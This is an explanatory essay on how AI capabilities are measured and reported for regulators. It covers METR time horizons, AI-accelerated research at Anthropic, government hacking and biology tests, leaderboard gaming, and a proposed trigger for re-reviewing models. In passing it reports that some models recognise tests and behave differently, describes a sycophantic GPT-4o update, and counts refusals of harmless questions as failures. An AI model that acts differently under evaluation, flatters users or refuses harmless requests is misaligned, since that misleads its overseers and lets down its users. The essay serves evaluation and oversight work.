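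Comparisons between models and people are much more fragile than the trend. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon differently, as the task length at which the success curves of a model and of people cross. The figure in its title depends on how well METR's paid testers did. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by this definition would be 35.9 minutes.

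Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about five minutes and o3's was nearly two hours, so the best models passed through this easier range around the time growth appeared to speed up. This may explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, but not why growth stayed fast once time horizons reached hours.

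### Tidy tasks and real work

Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so they might be a poor guide to other work. METR also looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a time horizon is incomplete without the kind of task it applies to.

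The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check, and the people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers, since someone who already knew the work would often be faster. It acknowledges that models did worse on messier tasks in the original paper, and that their performance dropped substantially in a later study when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

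METR's November tasks included some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how models perform in the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from capability index scores, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Only an enormous error would explain all of it, though, and other evidence also indicates a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's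 own staff. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index.

The time horizon is a good measure of how quickly models are improving at self-contained technical tasks, but an employer or regulator should not take a horizon of "one working week" to mean that a model can do a week of an experienced employee's work.

### A rate of progress without a release name

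Progress can also be measured at a company instead of in a model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

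Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of how METR worked. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

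The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

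The calculation needs scores and dates but no version labels. The ratio would still be 1.9 if Anthropic had sold every model since 2024 as "Claude 3.1". The result does depend on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*.) Someone who saw only the public releases could have argued that one unusually good model explained the rise.

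METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, progress without that help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could.

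Readers can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Its stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a real concern because a detailed account of what makes research faster would help a competitor. But METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR did have the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them.

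A company's pace can also matter before anyone has identified a dangerous model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. METR still thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

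### Government tests for specific dangers

Two government bodies test directly for the kinds of harm a model could do, which time horizons in hours of human work don't measure. They are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, the two bodies jointly tested the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Their tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development.

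#### Hacking

AISI began tracking models' hacking skills in 2023 and has made its tests harder as models have improved, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They come in four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert".

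A cyber range is a more realistic test. AISI builds a simulated network with several computers and weaknesses, gives the model a goal and leaves it to find and carry out the whole attack. The usual score is the average number of steps completed. This average may not show whether the model ever finished the attack; for example, a model that completes 60% of the steps every time has never taken over the network.

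Small improvements in a model's reliability at each step can greatly increase how often it completes a whole attack. If an attack has ten steps and the model has an 80% chance of succeeding at each, it completes the attack about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the attack 60% of the time. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the model can't retry, but the same effect appears in any task where one failure ruins the result.

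The number of attempts matters just as much. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, a model passes if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would pass 97% of the time. The 97% figure may be the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but it isn't comparable with a score based on single attempts.

AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview showed continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. In one range, "Cooling Tower", the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it in ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated networks were also vulnerable by design. AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for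 the trade publication DIGIT.

#### Help for novices in biology

In biology, testers often want to know whether a model makes an untrained person more capable. The model's own exam score doesn't measure this, because a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to carry out a correct answer in the laboratory. Testers can instead run an uplift study, in which they randomly divide novices into two groups, give both the same harmless laboratory task as a stand-in for a dangerous one, and let only one group use the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates.

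Uplift studies need many participants. Suppose 30 of 100 novices succeed with a search engine alone, and 42 of another 100 succeed when they also have the model. The uplift is 12 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −1 to 25, so the model might not have helped. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be 5 to 19. By the time researchers have recruited 800 people and finished the laboratory work, the developer may have released several newer models.

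#### AI research

Tests of AI research ability can use either approach. RE-Bench scores the model working alone on problems such as making a program run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small uplift study. Researchers randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains a model. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times.

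The 1.8 figure compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with working without a model. It also comes from a single task, which suits AI because the program's running time immediately shows whether a change worked. Choosing a research question offers no such feedback, and the rejected evaluation designs in METR's November tests suggest that models are much worse at it.

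### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at both finding and exploiting software flaws, and restricted it to selected organisations. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a different conclusion about each skill.

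To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a hacking index, using the same method as its general index. Mythos Preview, released in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

The sceptics' comparison had two problems. "Mythos Preview" referred to two snapshots, an early internal one and the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Some testers had used the early one, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the available tests were also nearly saturated, so the gap became clear only on newer ones such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

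Epoch AI also had to work out the highest possible score on each test. ExploitGym contains 898 real software flaws, but its makers estimate that an attacker can take full control through only 60 to 70% of them. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, so a model that exploited half of the flaws would get 77%.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

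Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that others had already scanned with AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Curl is only one project, but it is a better test of the model's advantage than the total number of flaws found, because other tools had already found the easy ones. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

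### How a general score can hide a jump

Suppose an index is the plain average of 20 tests, only one of which involves exploiting software. A new model scores 90% on that test, up from its predecessor's 10%, and its scores on the other 19 are unchanged. The index rises by 80 ÷ 20, or four points. A model that gained four points on every test would get the same index score, though it would be only slightly better at hacking than the predecessor.

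Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored less than five points above Claude Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but without protections, it produced working exploits ten times as often in Anthropic's Firefox test.

A hacking index would have shown that jump, but it can miss other differences. Most of the tests in Epoch AI's hacking index measure exploitation, and no public test of finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to distinguish the best models. A model that became far better at finding flaws but no better at exploiting them might therefore have scored barely higher on the index.

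## What a reporting standard would have to specify

A general score can hide a jump in one dangerous ability, so regulators need several measures and a common way of reporting them. Regulators should also expect developers to tailor their products to whatever the rules measure, as Nvidia did when it designed the H20 chip to fall 1% below an export limit. Developers already do this for public leaderboards, where the main reward is attention.

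### How scores become distorted

In early 2025, some developers could test several unreleased models on LMArena, a leaderboard based on public votes, and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in the period leading up to the release of Llama 4.

Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because every score contains some luck. To measure this, the researchers submitted the same model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Scores vary more widely when the variants really differ. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and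 1097, with nine models between them.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit how many private variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. But a leaderboard can't stop a company from comparing variants on its own computers, so a wider standard would also have to require developers to disclose how many variants they tried.

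Developers can also train on the test, or on questions like those in it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a benchmark of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks improved little.

The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has started a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes or bias. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators that hide some or all of their procedure. Publishing a sample of the questions is a reasonable compromise.

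Small differences in procedure can hide a real improvement from a regulator who sees only one set of scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both o1 and o3. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer to each question. When the test's makers asked for all the correct answers, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

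Elicitation is harder to standardise because different models respond best to different prompts. Giving every model the same prompt may therefore underestimate what some of them can do. But a tester who tries 50 prompts on the same questions will probably find one that happens to suit those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends tuning prompts on one set of questions, typically 70 to 80% of the total, and reporting the score on the rest. Testers should also log every setting they try.

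Holding back some of a test's questions for the final score makes the result fairer but less precise. On a 200-question test, a score of 50% has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 3.5 percentage points. If the tester holds back only 50 of those questions for the final score, the standard error doubles to about 7 points.

Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Testers can remove cues that distinguish a test from ordinary work. The International Network asks them to report any signs in the model's output that it recognised the test, but warns that a model may do so without mentioning it.

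#### One success or sixteen

Even an honestly reported score can hide how often a model fails. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), has 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four similar ones, and the researchers asked 18 models each question six times.

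The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. With four tries at each question in a group, they always got at least one of the 16 answers right. But the chance of getting all 16 right averaged only 86%.

A single question shows how these figures can differ so much. Suppose a model answers it correctly in five of six tries:

- Its single-try score is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%.
- Any four of the six tries include a correct answer, so its best-of-four score is 100%.
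- There are 15 ways to choose four of the six tries, and only five of them avoid the wrong answer. Its chance of four correct answers is therefore 5 ÷ 15, or 33%.

Small differences in single-try accuracy became large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right. Refusals accounted for 4.4 points of that gap, because the researchers counted a refusal of a harmless question as a failure. Raising Claude Sonnet 5.5's effort setting from low to maximum increased its consistency score from 35% to 68%.

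The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these percentages don't describe everyday reliability. People answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final groups correctly, so a person might not give 16 right answers in a row either.

Consistency matters more to a company that lets a model process payments than to an attacker who can keep trying. If testers report the number of tries and successes for each task, readers can calculate both the best-of-several score and the consistency score.

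### Documents that could carry a standard

Most published results lack even basic details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. It required only two settings for ordinary benchmarks, one that controls randomness and one that limits the length of the answer, and a few more details for agents. At least one required detail was missing in 96.5% of cases.

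Independent checks were also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. The researchers found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had used the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of those differences could be chance, because the researchers used the same 5% threshold for every benchmark.

Several existing documents could improve reporting. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft guide in January 2026 that covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton supported the guide's structure but objected that it treated repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty, when they should be a basic requirement. In their own study of 14 models,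 accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had barely improved. A separate NIST publication provides statistical methods for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark scores.

The International Network's guide gives more detail on elicitation. Testers who follow it record the model version, the hosting company, the settings and whether safeguards were on. The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union, so the guide could help governments accept one another's results. But it leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, most issues specific to agents, and uplift studies, which are among the things a regulator most needs.

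For dangerous abilities, the most detailed of these proposals is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a 28-item checklist for reporting chemistry and biology benchmarks. Developers would report the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, and which results would prove their conclusion wrong. The checklist improves the reporting of a test, but a developer could follow it perfectly and still use a poor test.

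Reed and colleagues, all of whom helped write STREAM, applied it to the safety reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the companies had published before STREAM existed. Each report included useful details that the others lacked, but none fully described its elicitation or gave concrete conditions that would overturn its conclusions. Report quality varied even more across the industry. For hacking tests, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that reporting ranged from detailed numerical results to minimal descriptions with no numbers.

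The EU's code of practice goes further than these voluntary checklists because companies that sign it promise that their tests will be internally valid (free of errors that would explain the result), externally valid (informative about use outside the test) and reproducible. METR (2025) published a template for companies that follow the code, with separate sections on testing standards and on updating a report. The code doesn't set a numerical limit on how much a model can change before it needs a full new review.

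The AI Capability Indicators from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rate AI on nine human abilities, including language, creativity and vision, with five levels for each. Non-specialists can easily understand the levels, which remain usable when a benchmark saturates. But the indicators describe the general state of AI, and five levels are too few to show gradual improvement between releases. They are much better suited to estimating which occupations AI could affect, and the OECD has since used them for this.

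### A minimum record

A regulator could combine these proposals into one short record for each configuration that a developer releases or uses extensively internally. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sensibly suggests including enough information for readers to interpret the result, judge its quality and, where feasible, repeat the test.

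The third column of the table lists what organisations already propose, require or publish. The last column lists additions inferred from the problems with each measure.

| Entry | Contents | Existing basis | Inferred addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Snapshot, settings, tools and safeguards | McCaslin and colleagues; International Network; Singapore Consensus | Routing rules and a hash of the weights |
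| Training compute | Total FLOP and how the developer counted it | EU notification rules | An entry even below the legal threshold |
| Capability index | Score and interval | Epoch AI's published index | The dated edition of the index |
| Time horizon | Horizons at 50% and 80% success, with intervals | METR's published estimates | The kind of task, stated beside the number |
| Specific dangers | Test results, number of runs and what would change the conclusion | McCaslin and colleagues, for chemistry and biology | Results with and without safeguards, for every danger tested |
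| Elicitation | Methods and settings tried | International Network | Staff hours, computing cost and number of variants |
| Change | Difference from the last fully reviewed configuration | EU code's rules on updating reports | The same tests on both configurations |
| Tester | Developer, outside organisation or both | Reuel and colleagues | Payments, conflicts of interest and limits on access |

A standard would have to specify the elicitation budget, because a low score after two hours of testing is much weaker evidence of safety than the same score after two months. Readers also need the budget to compare models fairly. If a developer spent $100,000 testing its new model and $5,000 testing the old one, part of the apparent gain may come from the extra effort.

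### A trigger based on measured change

The comparison with the last fully reviewed configuration can also determine when the next full review is due. The developer runs a short set of tests on that configuration and on every new one. If the difference on any measure reaches a set limit, the new configuration needs a full review and then becomes the reference.

The reference model must stay fixed between full reviews. Suppose the limit is five index points and a developer releases four updates that each add two points. Testers who compare each update with the previous version never see a gain of more than two points. If they instead compare each update with the last reviewed model, they see gains of two, four and then six points, so the third update triggers a review.

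Scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 data show the same pattern. GPT-5.2 scored 3.3 points above GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 scored 6.5 points above it. If GPT-5 had received a full review, GPT-5.4 would have needed a new one, although neither it nor GPT-5.2 gained as much as four points over the model before it.

The comparison is valid only if testers treat both configurations equally. When they adopt a better prompt or a new test, they have to use it on the old configuration too, so the developer must keep the old weights and settings available. Rerunning the old configuration also keeps one lucky score from distorting every later comparison. Testers need to replace saturated tests, because they would hide further gains.

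Developers could cheat by putting too little effort into testing the new configuration, or by testing the old one unusually well to raise the baseline. An outside tester could discourage both by repeating a random sample of the comparisons.

Changes in test results cannot reveal a danger that nobody has tested for. A regulator could therefore also require a full review after a fixed period, such as six months, and whenever a developer makes a change that the short tests don't cover.

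### Five releases under three triggers

Suppose a developer called Hazel releases five more configurations after a full review of Hazel 4. The index and hacking columns give each configuration's true abilities, which testers can only estimate.

| Release | Main change | Training compute (FLOP) | Index | Hacking success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel 4 (reviewed) | – | 2.0 × 10^25 | 150 | 10% |
| 1. Hazel 5 | A few days of post-training | 2.0 × 10^25 | 150.5 | 10% |
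| 2. Hazel 5.1 | New pretraining run to add languages | 5.0 × 10^25 | 151 | 11% |
| 3. Hazel 5.2 | More post-training | 5.2 × 10^25 | 153.5 | 13% |
| 4. Hazel 5.3 | More post-training | 5.4 × 10^25 | 156.5 | 15% |
| 5. Hazel 5.3, same name | Reinforcement learning on security | 5.6 × 10^25 | 157.5 | 55% |

A full review is worthwhile if, since the last one, the index has risen by at least five points or hacking success has risen by at least 20 percentage points. The name-based rule requires a review for each new whole number in the version name. The compute-based rule requires one when training compute has doubled since the last review. The change-based rule uses the measured gains in the index and hacking success.

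| Release | Name-based | Compute-based | Change-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needless review | No review needed | No review needed |
| 2 | No review needed | Needless review | No review needed |
| 3 | No review needed | No review needed | Probably no review |
| 4 | Missed | Missed | Probably reviewed |
| 5 | Missed | Missed | Almost certainly reviewed |

The name-based rule requires a review of Hazel 5, which hardly differs from Hazel 4, and no reviews after that. The compute-based rule requires a review of Hazel 5.1. That review is unnecessary by these two measures, although it might show that the safeguards work badly in the new languages. Neither rule requires a review of the last release, whose hacking success has more than tripled. An index alone would not show that jump either, because the score rises by only one point.

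The "probably" in the table comes from measurement error. Suppose the measured difference between two index scores has a standard error of 1.5 points. The true gain at release 3 is 3.5 points, so there is a 16% chance that the measured gain will reach five and trigger an early review. At release 4 the true gain is 6.5 points, with a 16% chance that the measured gain will fall below five and fail to trigger a review. If that happens, the gain still counts at the next release, because Hazel 4 remains the reference.

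Lowering the limit to 3.5 points reduces a regulator's chance of missing release 4 to about 2%, but raises the chance of an early review at release 3 to 50%. The lower limit is probably better, since an early review wastes some work while a missed one leaves a much stronger model unexamined.

The number of attempts matters even more for the hacking test. With 100 attempts on each configuration, testers would almost certainly detect the rise from 15% to 55%. With ten, they would miss it about one time in ten. Ten attempts would also produce many false alarms. If the true success rate rose only from 10% to 15%, testers would measure a rise of 20 points or more about one time in four.

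### Objections

The first cost is testing. The International Network considers it an open question which tests an organisation with little money should run first. Some tests are affordable, such as asking a model every question in Humanity's First Exam six times, which takes 3,264 answers that another model can grade. Long agent tests are much more expensive, and a single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost at least $17,000. Developers could use cheap tests for the trigger and save expensive ones for full reviews.

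A developer whose model is far below the frontier on the index could also file a shorter record, with only the configuration, the results of the cheap tests and the identity of the tester. This exemption should depend on the model's measured ability rather than the developer's size, because a small company can produce a very capable model by distillation. Paperwork adds to the burden, and Reuel and colleagues note that developers have rarely adopted documentation that requires them to re-enter the same information. Their system copies existing data automatically and accepts incomplete records.

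Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit what developers publish than what they report confidentially. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. The same arrangement could protect test questions that would help someone build a weapon. The public would still have to trust a conclusion it couldn't check, as it does with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic. So the developer should at least have to disclose what kind of information it withheld and whether the conclusion depends on it.

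Evaluation methods are also changing quickly, and a detailed standard could force testers to keep using bad ones. Anthropic had this problem with its own fixed rules. A regulator can reduce the risk by specifying in law what the record must contain and leaving the choice of tests to a list that experts update. STREAM calls itself "version 1" and says it expects revisions. The International Network recommends giving the tests themselves version numbers, with a new whole number for a significant design change and smaller increments for adjustments and bug fixes.

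Measures will sometimes disagree, as the index and the hacking test do for Hazel's last release. Averaging them would hide the danger, so one large rise should be enough to trigger a review. But more tests mean more false alarms. If five independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23%. Repeating the test that raised the alarm, with new questions and more attempts, would rule out most false alarms before a full review.

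The best argument for letting developers judge whether an update needs review is that they know what they changed and may suspect a problem that no test measures, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A purely numerical trigger would not have counted their concerns, but OpenAI, which was free to decide, released the update anyway. A better rule would let staff concerns trigger a review even when the measured change is small, and would require the developer to get the regulator's agreement before skipping a review triggered by the measurements.
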